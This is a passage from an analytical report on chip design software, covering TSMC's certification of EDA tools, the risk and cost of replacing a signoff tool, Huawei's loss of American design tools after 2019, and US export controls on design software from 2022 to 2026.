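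Neither list includes tools for logic synthesis, formal verification, emulation or RTL simulation. Cadence describes its synthesis tool, Genus, as "enabled" for TSMC's processes and mentions it separately from the tools in its certified methodology. Certification covers roughly the second half of the design sequence, where the result depends on the physical process. A chip company could check its RTL with any simulator it trusted, and TSMC would have no particular reason to object. Since verification takes most of the effort in chip design, a large share of the work needs no approval from a foundry.

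Certification tests resemble a real project. When Siemens EDA sought certification of its place-and-route tool, Aprisa, for TSMC's 5 nm and 4 nm processes, the trial ran the full physical implementation flow. The resulting layout had to meet the signoff criteria for layout rules, agreement with the netlist, timing and power, according to New Electronics' *Siemens extends support of multiple IC design solutions for TSMC's latest processes*. Customers could then ask TSMC for the files that Aprisa needs, so certification gives them the data to run a tool as well as evidence that it works.

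Calibre has the strongest position of any certified tool. Siemens lists it as certified for layout checking on every TSMC process in its table, from 0.18 micrometers to A14. Kundojjala and colleagues write that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to be "Calibre-clean" before tape-out.

They do not explain why a foundry would favor one checker, but some reasons seem likely. A written rule can be ambiguous, for example about how to measure the distance between two corners, so two checkers may give different results for the same shape. Treating one program's result as final avoids a dispute between the foundry and its customer. The foundry's engineers can also write and debug each rule in one language first, then use the results to test the versions in other languages. Large chips contain blocks from several suppliers, and if all the suppliers used the same checker, the team that combines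 the blocks is less likely to find new violations. Kleinhans makes the broader point that a foundry may prefer to deal with only a few toolmakers because each one requires extensive cooperation.

TSMC's certifications cast doubt on the claim that it requires Calibre. TSMC has certified Synopsys's IC Validator for both kinds of layout check on N2P and A16, and Synopsys sells it for full-chip signoff. Cadence includes its own checker, Pegasus, in its certified flow for N2. It would be odd for TSMC to certify these tools for signoff and then refuse their results. Perhaps TSMC still wants a final Calibre run from most customers, or perhaps customers do one as a precaution. Calibre's large market share would be consistent with either. The evidence supports calling Calibre the reference tool, but it does not establish that a layout must pass Calibre before TSMC will manufacture it.

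### Replacing one signoff tool

Suppose that a company designing a 3 nm chip wants to replace PrimeTime, its timing signoff tool, with a cheaper one that TSMC has not certified. Its engineers would have to do roughly the following:

1. Get the process data into a form that the new tool can read. TSMC supplies files for certified tools, so here the vendor or the customer would have to convert them.
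2. Rewrite the scripts that control the tool. The timing targets can stay, because most tools read the same format for those.
3. Run both tools on an earlier chip whose real speed the company has measured, at every corner.
4. Find the cause of every significant difference, which could be the new tool, the converted files or a mistake in the scripts.
5. Run both tools on the current design. Each repair to a slow path changes the layout, so power analysis and layout checking have to run again.
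6. Keep paying for PrimeTime until at least one chip has come back from the factory and worked.

Even a small error in the new tool's delay estimates can break a chip. A 3 GHz chip has 333 picoseconds per clock cycle, so if the tool underestimates delays by 2 percent, it can be off by nearly 7 picoseconds. A path that appears to have 3 picoseconds to spare will actually be about 4 too slow. If the tool overestimates delays instead, the chip will still work, but the team will waste area and power speeding up paths that were already fast enough.

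A new synthesis tool would cause more rework than a new timing signoff tool but would probably be less dangerous, because later steps can catch synthesis mistakes. Few steps remain after timing signoff, and none would catch an error in the delays, so the error might go unnoticed until the finished chip runs too slowly.

The cost of redoing a failed leading-edge chip, $50 million to $100 million, puts a price on this risk. If the uncertified tool raises the chance of failure by five percentage points, which is an assumption and not a measurement, the expected loss is

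0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, up to 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million.

That leaves out the 6-to-12-month delay. Kundojjala and colleagues value a six-month head start for a $200 million product at more than $100 million. Five percent of that adds $5 million, bringing the total to between $7.5 million and $10 million.

The possible savings are modest by comparison. By the same estimates, a chip company without its own factories spends $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer each year on tools, licensed blocks and verification. For 100 engineers on a two-year project, that comes to $16 million to $30 million. If the new timing tool saved $2 million of this, the switch would stop paying off once it added 2 to 4 percentage points to the risk of failure, or little more than 1 point if the cost of the delay is included. A company that tapes out only a few chips a year would struggle to show that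 a new tool adds less than one point of risk, so most managers would keep PrimeTime.

A company that cannot buy PrimeTime must instead compare using the uncertified tool with having no chip. An expected loss of even $10 million is small next to the $40 million that Kundojjala and colleagues give as the cost of a set of masks. The company might tolerate much higher risks too. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of failure, a chip would need one extra attempt on average. That would cost $50 million to $100 million and add 6 to 12 months, which a large company with state support could perhaps bear. Switching costs explain why customers with a choice stay with their vendors, but they are a weaker reason to expect a customer without a choice to give up.

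### Could leading-edge design proceed without the big three?

On paper, a designer could make a leading-edge chip with tools from either Synopsys or Cadence alone. The certification record does not support the claim that nobody can design such a chip without Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, if that means a designer needs all three. Synopsys has certified digital and analog flows for A16, as well as a certified layout checker. Cadence lists certified digital, analog and signoff tools for the same process. Kundojjala and colleagues cite a statement by Synopsys in early 2025 that a large American cloud company had taped out a 2 nm test chip using only Synopsys's flow.

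Siemens EDA's own table, dated July 2026, shows no certified place-and-route tool for A16 and no certified custom-design tool for any TSMC process below 12 nm. Its place-and-route tool, Aprisa, was certified for N2P in April 2026, roughly a year and a half after the main Synopsys and Cadence tools. Siemens is rich, has long had access to TSMC's data, and makes the standard layout checker, yet it still trails Synopsys and Cadence in getting these tools certified. A newcomer without those advantages would probably take longer.

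Cadence's progress shows that customers will change even a central tool. It won 10 customers for its full digital flow in 2014 and 50 in 2019, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and by late 2022 all 20 of the largest semiconductor companies used its digital software. Customers moved when Cadence offered a better result, despite the cost of switching. But they moved from one certified American vendor to another, so this is evidence against dependence on Synopsys alone, and little evidence of whether they could do without the certified American vendors as a group.

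Smaller vendors are better evidence, at least for single steps. In 2024 TSMC named four companies in its full-line certification program, and the fourth was Ansys, then independent. Synopsys's entry for checking voltage drop and wire wear on N2 referred to Ansys's tool, so an outside specialist had become part of a leading vendor's certified flow. Synopsys later bought Ansys. TSMC's alliance had 13 members in April 2026, including specialists such as Silvaco and Lorentz Solution. (Empyrean, a Chinese toolmaker, had been a member in 2024 but no longer was.) Membership does not mean that TSMC has certified a company's tools for its newest processes, and none of these specialists sells a full flow.

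Open file formats also weaken the strong claim. The finished GDSII file contains shapes, which are the same whichever program drew them. A designer could place and route a block with an uncertified tool, then check the result with certified signoff tools, and the foundry would receive a normal file. Something like this already happens. Siemens says it is working with large customers on N2 production tape-outs with Aprisa, even though the tool's support for the newest 2 nm variant is still in early access. But open formats cannot supply the content of the kit or the signoff tools the designer would need at the end.

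"No tool exists" and "no foundry will accept the result" are different obstacles, and a lack of process data is a third:

| Obstacle | Example at TSMC | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No program can do the step | Backside power wiring, before toolmakers wrote new flows for A16 | Years of development |
| A program exists but has no files for the process | Aprisa on uncertified processes at 65 nm and older, where Siemens offers to supply the files | The foundry's data, or files from the toolmaker |
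| The foundry has not approved the tool | Aprisa on A14, still in progress in July 2026 | Tests, and a decision by the foundry |

For most steps at the leading edge, all three obstacles currently favor the same few vendors. In July 2026, Synopsys and Cadence were the only options for place and route on A16. This is good support for a narrower version of the claim, that nobody can take a leading-edge design through TSMC's certified process without at least one of those two companies.

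Some of these obstacles could be removed faster than others. Writing a router for a new transistor takes years, but a foundry can change its approval policy as soon as it is willing to accept the risk. TSMC has little reason to do so while nearly all its customers can buy certified tools. A Chinese foundry whose customers had lost access to those tools would have a strong reason to share its process data with local toolmakers and accept more failed chips while the toolmakers' software improved.

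## Huawei's loss of access to American design tools since 2019

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, has worked under an American ban on new design software since May 2019. No other large commercial chip designer has been cut off for so long, and few were better placed to cope. HiSilicon had about 7,000 employees by 2020, and *U.S. strikes at a Huawei prize* (Horwitz, 2020) described its Kirin phone processors as on par with those of Apple and Qualcomm. Seven years after the ban began, Huawei is still releasing new chips. The lesson about design software depends on which tools HiSilicon used, which is not public, and on how much of the damage came from losing its foundry, TSMC.

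### The Entity List, May 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List on May 16, 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites Huawei's indictment in New York on charges that included supplying Iran in breach of American sanctions. BIS set a presumption of denial for export licenses and exempted only shipments already on their way. It soon added a temporary general license, but mostly to keep existing phone networks and handsets running.

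HiSilicon first lost access to software updates. Synopsys told its employees to stop sending them to Huawei and put new sales of licensed design blocks on hold, according to a Nikkei report summarized in CDRInfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys*. Cadence faced the same penalties as Synopsys if it kept supplying Huawei. HiSilicon therefore lost bug fixes, the vendors' technical advice and support for new processes.

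After the listing, HiSilicon could keep using software it had already acquired, Horwitz reported. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, expected the main problems to start when the licenses ran out. Until then Huawei could sell chips it had already designed, so Fuller put the effect of the tool ban at least two years away.

The ban also left Huawei's chip supply mostly intact. American export law generally did not cover chips that TSMC made in Taiwan, even if HiSilicon had designed them with American software and TSMC had made them on American machines. Fuller argues that American officials had drawn the wrong lesson from ZTE, a weaker Chinese rival that nearly collapsed in 2018 when the United States cut off its American supplies. ZTE depended on chips it bought from American companies, while Huawei designed many of its own.

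### How the rules reached the foundry

In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce complained in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei was still designing chips with American software and having them made in overseas foundries. BIS closed this route by changing the foreign direct product rule twice.

The first took effect on May 15, 2020, and covered chip designs and finished chips made abroad. For designs, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) uses design software as its example: if Huawei produces a chip design with such a tool, the design is subject to American export law, wherever the engineers work. Ordinary 3D991 software was enough to bring a design under the rule. A foundry needed an export license to deliver a chip made to Huawei's design if it had used equipment that was itself a product of American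 technology, including testing equipment. Foundries had until September 14 to deliver chips already in production on May 15.

Fortune (2020), citing Nikkei Asian Review, reported that TSMC stopped taking new Huawei orders within days. But the rule covered only chips designed by Huawei, so Huawei could still buy finished processors from other companies. Horwitz also noted that the rule did not cover chips that a foundry shipped to a third party, such as a manufacturer assembling Huawei's devices.

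The second change, on August 17, removed the condition that Huawei had designed the chip. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2020) requires a supplier to get an export license for any chip made with the specified American software or equipment if the supplier knows that the chip will go into a Huawei product or that Huawei is a party to the sale. Fortune (2020) reported that MediaTek, Samsung, NXP and STMicroelectronics might need licenses as a result. BIS refused an industry association's request to exempt older analog chips, at nodes such as 28 nm and 130 nm, but promised to judge applications case by case when a chip could support only equipment below the 5G level.

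| Transaction | From May 2019 | From May 2020 | From August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys sends HiSilicon a tool update | Export license needed | Export license needed | Export license needed |
| HiSilicon runs a copy it already has | Possible while the software license lasts | Still possible, but the new design falls under US export law | As from May 2020 |
| TSMC makes a HiSilicon design for Huawei | Generally allowed | Export license needed, with a grace period to September 14 | Export license needed |
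| MediaTek sells Huawei a chip of its own design, made by TSMC | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | Export license needed |

### Which loss hurt more?

The foundry rule worked in four months. HiSilicon could still finish chip layouts, but it had no foundry to manufacture them at the leading edge. If it had kept access to TSMC and lost only tool updates, it could have continued selling its existing chips and designing new ones for the processes its software already supported.

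Huawei ordered heavily from TSMC before the September 2020 deadline. Fuller estimated that Huawei's stocks of some chips would last up to 18 months, or until about March 2022. After that, Huawei would depend largely on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. In early 2021 SMIC was mass-producing chips at 14 nm, while TSMC and Samsung were at 5 nm. SMIC had ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the kind used to print the finest patterns, but the Dutch government had not allowed its export.

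The August rule formally covers SMIC as well. It applies to transfers within a country, so a chip that SMIC makes for Huawei on American machines needs an export license even if it never leaves China. But the US government has much less leverage over SMIC, whose customers are mostly Chinese, than over TSMC.

American design software played a smaller part in the foundry cut-off than the rules might suggest. BIS could claim jurisdiction over a chip made abroad because of either the American software used to design it or the American equipment used to make it, and the equipment alone would have been enough to stop TSMC. Nearly every chip factory in the world buys from the same equipment makers, led by the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, according to Horwitz.

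### What Huawei did about its tools

HiSilicon may simply have kept using the software it had. A former employee of its Belgian subsidiary told DIGITIMES in 2023 that the company bought an enormous number of ten-year licenses in 2019, for tools that already supported 7 nm. If so, some of them could run until 2029. But this is one anonymous account, and any sale after the listing took effect would have needed an export license.

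Richardson and Aarne, AI policy researchers writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cite much shorter terms of one to three years. They also report a rumor that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the export controls of October 2022. Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than three years by then, so that sale would have needed an export license too. The length of the term matters because the tools need valid keys. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that three former Cadence customers could still download software after the bureau listed them, but lacked the keys to most of it.

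Huawei also looked for access through other companies. Fuller writes that it proposed a "joint development" with STMicroelectronics that would have let it use the European company's tools, but the toolmakers' contracts forbid such sharing and the idea failed. Richardson and Aarne consider whether Huawei used unlicensed copies, gaps in the rules or purchases through intermediaries. They think intermediaries are the most likely route but have no direct evidence that Huawei used them. The Commerce Department has investigated whether Synopsys supplied HiSilicon through affiliates in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys Probed for Allegedly Supplying Chip Design Software to Chinese Companies*. Electronics360 reported that Synopsys confirmed a subpoena about "certain Chinese entities" and denied wrongdoing.

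Huawei's investment arm funded Chinese design software startups. Fuller thought in 2021 that developing a full set of substitutes for the American tools would take far too long to help, if it could succeed at all. Huawei announced a partial set in 2023. According to CGTN (2023), its rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said in a February 28 speech, which the company confirmed on March 24, that Huawei and domestic partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above and would finish verifying them that year.

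"Above" here means larger sizes and therefore older processes. Some coverage reversed this, including Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Develops Design Tools for 14nm Chips Amid US Ban*, which described tools for "14nm and more advanced chips". Xu also mentioned 78 tools, which TechNode (2023) describes as replacements for American and European software and hardware development tools in general, so only some of them are for designing chips. Gao, in *Chinese tech conglomerate Huawei makes breakthroughs in EDA tools for 14nm chips*, reports the more modest claim that the 78 tools could "basically" keep Huawei's research and development going. These reports don't establish that Huawei had a full design flow, even at 14 nm.

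### The chips since 2023

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S, that SMIC had made on a 7 nm process. The chip's layout must have been final months earlier. At that time, according to Xu, Huawei's own tools were for 14 nm and older processes and had not been fully verified. Huawei is therefore unlikely to have designed the whole chip with them. It could still have used them or other Chinese tools for early steps such as RTL simulation, which depend little on the manufacturing process.

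Huawei's later phone chips have improved without reaching a new generation of manufacturing. SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on a process called N+3, which Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, still classes with 7 nm. Lee also reports that the chip remains significantly less efficient than its foreign peers. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*, describes a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, a tighter spacing than on Intel's new 18A process, but its transistor density is 38 percent lower.

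On October 1, 2026, Huawei launched the Mate 90 series. The most expensive of its three main models uses a new processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, while the cheaper models use the Kirin 9030 and 9035. Bùi describes the 9050 Pro as Huawei's first "LogicFolding" chip in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that the aim is to shorten signal paths instead of shrinking the transistors. This makes sense for a company that cannot get smaller transistors.

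Huawei's AI chips, sold under the name Ascend, are harder to use as evidence. The Ascend 910B and 910C followed a model that TSMC had made before the cut-off, and in September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950 for 2026. But in 2024 the teardown company TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a 910B, which suggests that TSMC silicon reached Huawei despite the foundry ban. Such a chip is a poor guide to what Huawei can do with Chinese factories.

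Examining these products does not show what software was used to design them. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said in 2023 that nobody could tell from looking at the Kirin 9000S how Huawei had got its design tools, DIGITIMES reported. Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, reports Huawei's claim that its newest phone chip contains no American-made components, but this does not rule out American design software, which is not a component. Huawei has used such labels loosely before. It said that 8 percent of the 50,000 5G base stations it sold in 2019 contained no American technology, because they used HiSilicon's chips, but HiSilicon was designing its chips with American software at the time.

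### Did the cut-off work?

Huawei's new chips can be read as evidence that the cutoff failed. They contradict Fuller's 2021 judgment that designing chips without American tools would be "basically impossible" for Huawei, unless Huawei never stopped using those tools. If Huawei replaced them, the United States has lost its leverage over the company. If Huawei is still running old or improperly obtained copies, it remains dependent on American tools and the problem is enforcement. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that supports a version of the first possibility for the controls in general.

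Huawei's chips after the cut-off came late and on an old process. The Kirin 9000S arrived about three years after the September 2020 deadline, and Huawei went from being roughly level with Apple and Qualcomm to clearly behind them. One analyst told Horwitz in 2020 that HiSilicon would either be unable to make chips at all or no longer be at the leading edge, and the second part of that forecast has held up well. The cut-off as a whole does seem to have set Huawei back, but these facts do not separate the effect of losing design tools from the effect of losing TSMC.

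The timing suggests that manufacturing, more than software, held Huawei back. A new chip needs both a finished design and a factory that can make it, so its release date depends on whichever is ready last. According to Kleinhans, SMIC was still at 14 nm in early 2021, and reports that it could make 7 nm chips appeared only in 2022. Huawei could hardly have sold a 7 nm phone chip from SMIC much before 2023, whatever software it had. HiSilicon could already design 7 nm chips before the listing, and an analyst at DIGITIMES suggested that it may have just adapted the older Kirin 9000. Richardson and Aarne make a similar argument about the early bans on design software, which all came with limits on hardware. They think observers blamed the software bans for damage that the hardware limits had done.

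Losing the tools may still have harmed HiSilicon. If it needed two extra years to work around missing updates, but had to wait three years for a factory anyway, the delay would not show in its release dates. The ban might also have raised its costs, taken up engineers' time or reduced its chips' performance.

The argument that manufacturing limited Huawei more than design software did is strongest for its 2023 chips and weaker for its newest ones. Software from 2019 could probably handle SMIC's later 7 nm processes if SMIC supplied design kits that the old versions could read. The 2019 software is less suited to stacked chips, because Synopsys and Cadence released their main platforms for designing those in 2020 and 2021, after they had stopped supplying Huawei. To design the Kirin 9050 Pro, Huawei must have written new tools, obtained them from another source, or adapted older ones. Any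 of these would have got around part of the ban, but Huawei would have become independent of American tools only if it wrote the new ones itself or bought them from a Chinese toolmaker.

Better evidence could come from several places:

- The dates on which HiSilicon finished its designs and SMIC's process became ready for them. If finished designs waited for the factory, manufacturing was the limit. If the factory waited for designs, the tools or the engineers were.
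- Chips that SMIC makes on the same process for Chinese companies that can still buy current American tools. If these are just as dense and efficient as Huawei's, the gap to foreign chips comes from the factory. If they are clearly better, Huawei is probably paying a price for its tools.
- SMIC's design kits for N+2 and N+3, which would show which vendors' tools, and which versions, SMIC supports. An outsider who saw only Chinese formats would have good reason to believe that Huawei had replaced its signoff tools.
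- License records at Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which could confirm or rule out the ten-year purchase. If it happened, Huawei's designs after 2029 will be a much better test of its independence than anything it has released so far.

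## The 2022 and 2024 export rules on specific kinds of design software

Unlike the Huawei rules, which depend on who the buyer is, another set of American rules depends mainly on what the software does, so most companies in China can still buy most design tools freely. BIS issued the first of these rules in 2022, for tools that design chips with gate-all-around transistors, and added more kinds of software in December 2024. Vendors lose few sales under this approach, but it is difficult to decide which tools count as advanced.

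### Software for gate-all-around chips

The 2022 rule came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and militarily useful civilian goods. Each member controls exports of those items under its own law. Most American allies belong to the group, but China does not. In December 2021 the members agreed to add software for designing gate-all-around chips to the lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) put the decision into American law on August 15, 2022, and the software control took effect on October 14. Because the allies had agreed to the same control, a Chinese company could not, in theory, turn to a European or Japanese supplier.

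BIS called gate-all-around transistors key to processes of 3 nm and below. It expected the resulting chips to be faster, more energy-efficient and more resistant to radiation, which would make them useful in defense and communications satellites.

The new control list entry, ECCN 3D006, covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with any gate-all-around structure, if the software is also specially designed either to take a design from RTL code to a GDSII layout or to optimize power or timing. Exporters need a license to send this software to China, for national security reasons.

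The rule defines the transistor by "a common gate structure that surrounds and controls current in all" of its channels, the strips of silicon that carry the current. TSMC's N2 transistors meet this definition, but its 3 nm transistors, which have fins, do not. A Chinese company could keep buying tools to design a 3 nm chip for TSMC to make, unless another rule applied.

A gate-all-around transistor is easy to identify, but the phrase "specially designed" is much harder to apply. In the regulations it refers, roughly, to properties that a product acquired in development and that are peculiarly responsible for its relevant function. A place-and-route tool such as Innovus, which handles both FinFET and gate-all-around transistors, treats a standard cell largely as a box with a size, some pins and a set of delays, and takes the details of the manufacturing process from the foundry's files. A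 customer who buys the current version to design a 7 nm chip may well get a program that could also lay out a gate-all-around chip, given the right files. 3D006 could therefore cover nearly every up-to-date layout tool or hardly any, depending on how the phrase is read.

BIS acknowledged the problem in the rule itself. It wrote that design software is distinguished by its capabilities for working with specific transistor types, not "by the type or architecture of integrated circuit." It said officials could find it difficult to tell whether a program was specially designed for the purpose, since some of the relevant information might be proprietary.

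BIS applied the control to the tool whether or not a process design kit comes with it. Controlling a tool only when the vendor supplied it with a gate-all-around kit might have been a simpler test, because the kit specifies the foundry's transistor. But a vendor could then have avoided the rule by sending the tool alone and letting the foundry provide the kit, as foundries normally do. BIS chose the broader control to prevent this, although it means the rule doesn't use the kit, which is the clearest sign of what the customer will design.

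BIS asked the industry which software features were particularly suited to designing gate-all-around circuits, and suggested candidates including routing, timing analysis across many corners, and the handling of power and heat. Companies had 30 days to comment. Most of these features are useful for any advanced chip, so a list of them would not distinguish software for gate-all-around circuits from software for other advanced chips very well. Functions written for a specific manufacturing process would distinguish them better, and a vendor could perhaps leave those functions out of the version it sells in China.

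The 2022 rule probably had little immediate effect. SMIC had only recently reached 7 nm, so no Chinese foundry could have made a gate-all-around chip that year. The rule mattered mostly to Chinese companies planning to have such chips made abroad.

### The December 2024 additions

On December 2, 2024, BIS released a much longer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Most of it concerns chipmaking equipment, but it also restricts several kinds of software used to design chips or prepare them for manufacture. (It also states that a license key has the same classification as the software it unlocks, and BIS put the Chinese toolmaker Empyrean on the Entity List the same day.)

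The first new entry, 3D992.b, covers tools for combining several dies in one package. A covered tool must offer floor planning and be able to design or simulate the dies and the package together. BIS probably wanted to control these tools because a company that cannot get smaller transistors can still build a more powerful product by joining several dies. Huawei had already lost access to the main American platforms for this work, and 3D992.b extends the license requirement to every other buyer in China.

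This entry is easier to apply than 3D006 because a vendor knows whether its product has those functions, but it may cover more than BIS intended. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the software must support complex three-dimensional floorplans and run advanced simulations that detect signal degradation and electromagnetic interference. The legal text contains neither condition, so exporting a fairly ordinary tool for designing a two-die laptop processor could require a license.

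Entry 3D993.b covers design software for multipatterning. When the lines on a layer are too close together for a lithography machine to print at once, a foundry can split the pattern among two or more masks and print them in turn. SMIC depends on this technique because it has no EUV machines. The design software has to ensure that the layout can be split, for example by assigning neighboring wires to different masks.

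Entry 3D993.c covers computational lithography software, which is used to prepare the masks. Light blurs very small shapes, so a square on the mask may print as a rounded blob. The software predicts this distortion and alters the mask to compensate. Earlier controls covered such software only for EUV lithography. BIS was concerned that uncontrolled versions could help older deep ultraviolet machines print features smaller than 40 nm. The main users are foundries and mask makers, so this entry affects a company like SMIC more directly than it affects a chip designer.

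The multipatterning entry, 3D993.b, has much the same classification problem as 3D006. It applies to software "designed or modified" for chips that use multipatterning. Foundries have used the technique since roughly the 20 nm generation, so any modern layout tool has to support it. Read literally, the entry could cover a large part of the standard design flow, including tools that BIS had left under 3D991. Its license requirement is lighter, however, because BIS put 3D993 under the same provision as a group of machines that it considered too widely used in ordinary chipmaking to justify a nationwide requirement.

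| Control | Software | When a sale to China needs an export license |
|---|---|---|
| 3D006 (2022) | Layout, power and timing tools specially designed for gate-all-around chips | Any buyer |
| 3D992.b (2024) | Tools for combining several dies | Any buyer |
| 3D993.b and 3D993.c (2024) | Multipatterning and computational lithography | Narrower requirement, shared with equipment that has many ordinary uses |
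| End-use rule (clarified 2024) | Any design software subject to US export law | The seller knows it will be used to design an advanced chip that will be made in China |

The end-use rule in the last row may be the most important of these controls. It covers design software of any classification, along with programs that simulate the physics of a transistor. A seller needs an export license if it knows that the customer will use the software to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China. For processors, "advanced-node" means roughly 16 or 14 nm and below. A seller can still supply a place-and-route tool for washing machine chips without a license, but not if it knows the customer will use the tool to lay out a 7 nm processor for SMIC to make.

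This rule depends on whether the seller knows, or has reason to know, what the customer is designing, not on what the tool was specially designed for. Vendors often learn what a customer is designing because the customer asks for help with a particular foundry's files. A customer that wants to hide a 7 nm project can buy the tool for an older process and avoid asking for such help, but it will then have to solve its technical problems alone.

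These rules also apply only if an export takes place. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long held that a foreigner can use software on an American server without an export, but only if the user cannot download the program and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. In principle, a Chinese engineer could use a restricted design tool this way. It would be difficult in practice because advice from the vendor's staff could count as controlled technology.

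### Checking designs at the factory

BIS can also control the chip instead of the design software, by requiring the foundry to check what it has been asked to manufacture. This works even if the customer designed the chip with unlicensed copies of the software or with Chinese tools.

The check is difficult, though, because the American limits on AI chips depend on computing performance, which a layout file does not list. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that this was not enough, because chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have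 another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts prohibited the foundry from analyzing the design file, and even a foundry that could read the file might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

By January 2025, TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei AI processor, so that month BIS based a new rule on things a foundry can verify: the process node and the number of transistors. The rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, so the foundry needs a license to send it anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption.

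One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the chip comes from a trusted designer. "Approved" designers have applied to BIS and passed a review by several government agencies. "Authorized" designers have a temporary status that depends mostly on where they are based. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and must not be located in China or have a Chinese parent. They also agree to give the foundry information about their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS. If the designer is neither, the foundry or an approved packaging company may still overcome the presumption by confirming the transistor count.

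Under the 2025 text, a designer could be authorized on these terms until April 13, 2026. After that, it also had to apply for approval, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. A designer that applied on April 14, for example, would have kept the status until October 11 and then needed BIS's approval to remain a trusted designer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened these rules on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a place to which AI chip exports need a license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule also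 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need a license for AI chips. An unapproved designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get an advanced chip made at TSMC, even if it has no connection with China. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no new control on design software.

Checks by the foundry work only if it obeys American law, which SMIC has little reason to do. The end-use rule on software partly fills this gap because it applies when the chip will be made in China. Together, the rules make the foundry responsible for checking advanced Chinese designs sent to Taiwan, and the toolmaker responsible for those sent to SMIC. The toolmaker's job is harder because it has to assess a chip that may not exist yet.

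### Narrow or broad controls

The broad alternative, which Kleinhans connects with the Cotton–McCaul letter, is to require an export license for every sale of design software to China. BIS would do this by designating all design software a "foundational technology". In 2022, it used the same law, which covers "emerging and foundational" technologies, to control gate-all-around software.

Under a broad rule, vendors would not have to decide what a tool was specially designed for. A restricted company would also find it harder to buy through an intermediary in China, because the intermediary would need a license too. The rule would not have to be a ban, since BIS could still approve sales to makers of washing machine chips. But BIS would have to process many applications for harmless products, and customers could never be sure their licenses would be renewed.

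Douglas Fuller opposed broad controls in a 2020 paper titled "Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face". The same year, the consultancy Compass Lexecon studied the effects of "stricter, unilateral" controls. Cadence, which had an obvious interest in the result, paid for the study, and opponents of broad controls have used it. Kleinhans cites both works for the estimate that the big three held 90 percent of China's design software market. Supporters of broad controls can also use that figure as evidence that Chinese customers had few alternatives.

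The commercial argument against a broad rule is that it would cost American vendors money they spend on research. Kleinhans gives 2021 sales in China of $659.8 million for Synopsys and $378.2 million for Cadence, a total of $1,038 million. Toolmakers typically spend more than 35 percent of revenue on research and development, so those sales supported roughly

0.35 × $1,038 million = $363 million

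of research a year, if each dollar of revenue contributes equally. China was also a growing market. Both companies' quarterly sales there tripled between early 2017 and early 2022, when they made up about 16 percent of total revenue.

Losing this money would hurt the vendors, but they would probably keep their technical lead. They would still have about 84 percent of their revenue, and no large foreign competitor is ready to take over the Chinese market. Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American machine may be able to get a Japanese one.

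The stronger objection is that a broad rule would help Chinese toolmakers. Kleinhans thought in 2022 that no Chinese company would offer a competitive full flow within the decade, but that Chinese alternatives for particular steps or types of chip were very likely to appear much sooner. Chinese toolmakers need customers to pay for development and report bugs. Under narrow controls, a Chinese company designing 28 nm chips can keep its American tools and has little reason to try a local one. A broad license requirement would give it a reason, even if BIS approved every application, because BIS could later stop approving them.

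The better approach depends partly on the government's goal. If it wants to slow China's progress on the most advanced chips, the end-use rule already covers any design tool for an advanced chip to be made in China, without restricting tools for ordinary chips. A broad rule would add little except protection against customers who lie about their projects. Narrow controls are much less useful for bargaining, since few Chinese companies would notice if BIS lifted them. In May 2025 the government halted most sales to the whole country.

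Neither side has much evidence about how the narrow rules have affected Chinese chips. The Huawei case suggests that manufacturing was the main constraint, at least until 2023. If that is still true, the narrow rules have probably made less difference than the controls on chipmaking equipment.

### The MATCH Act

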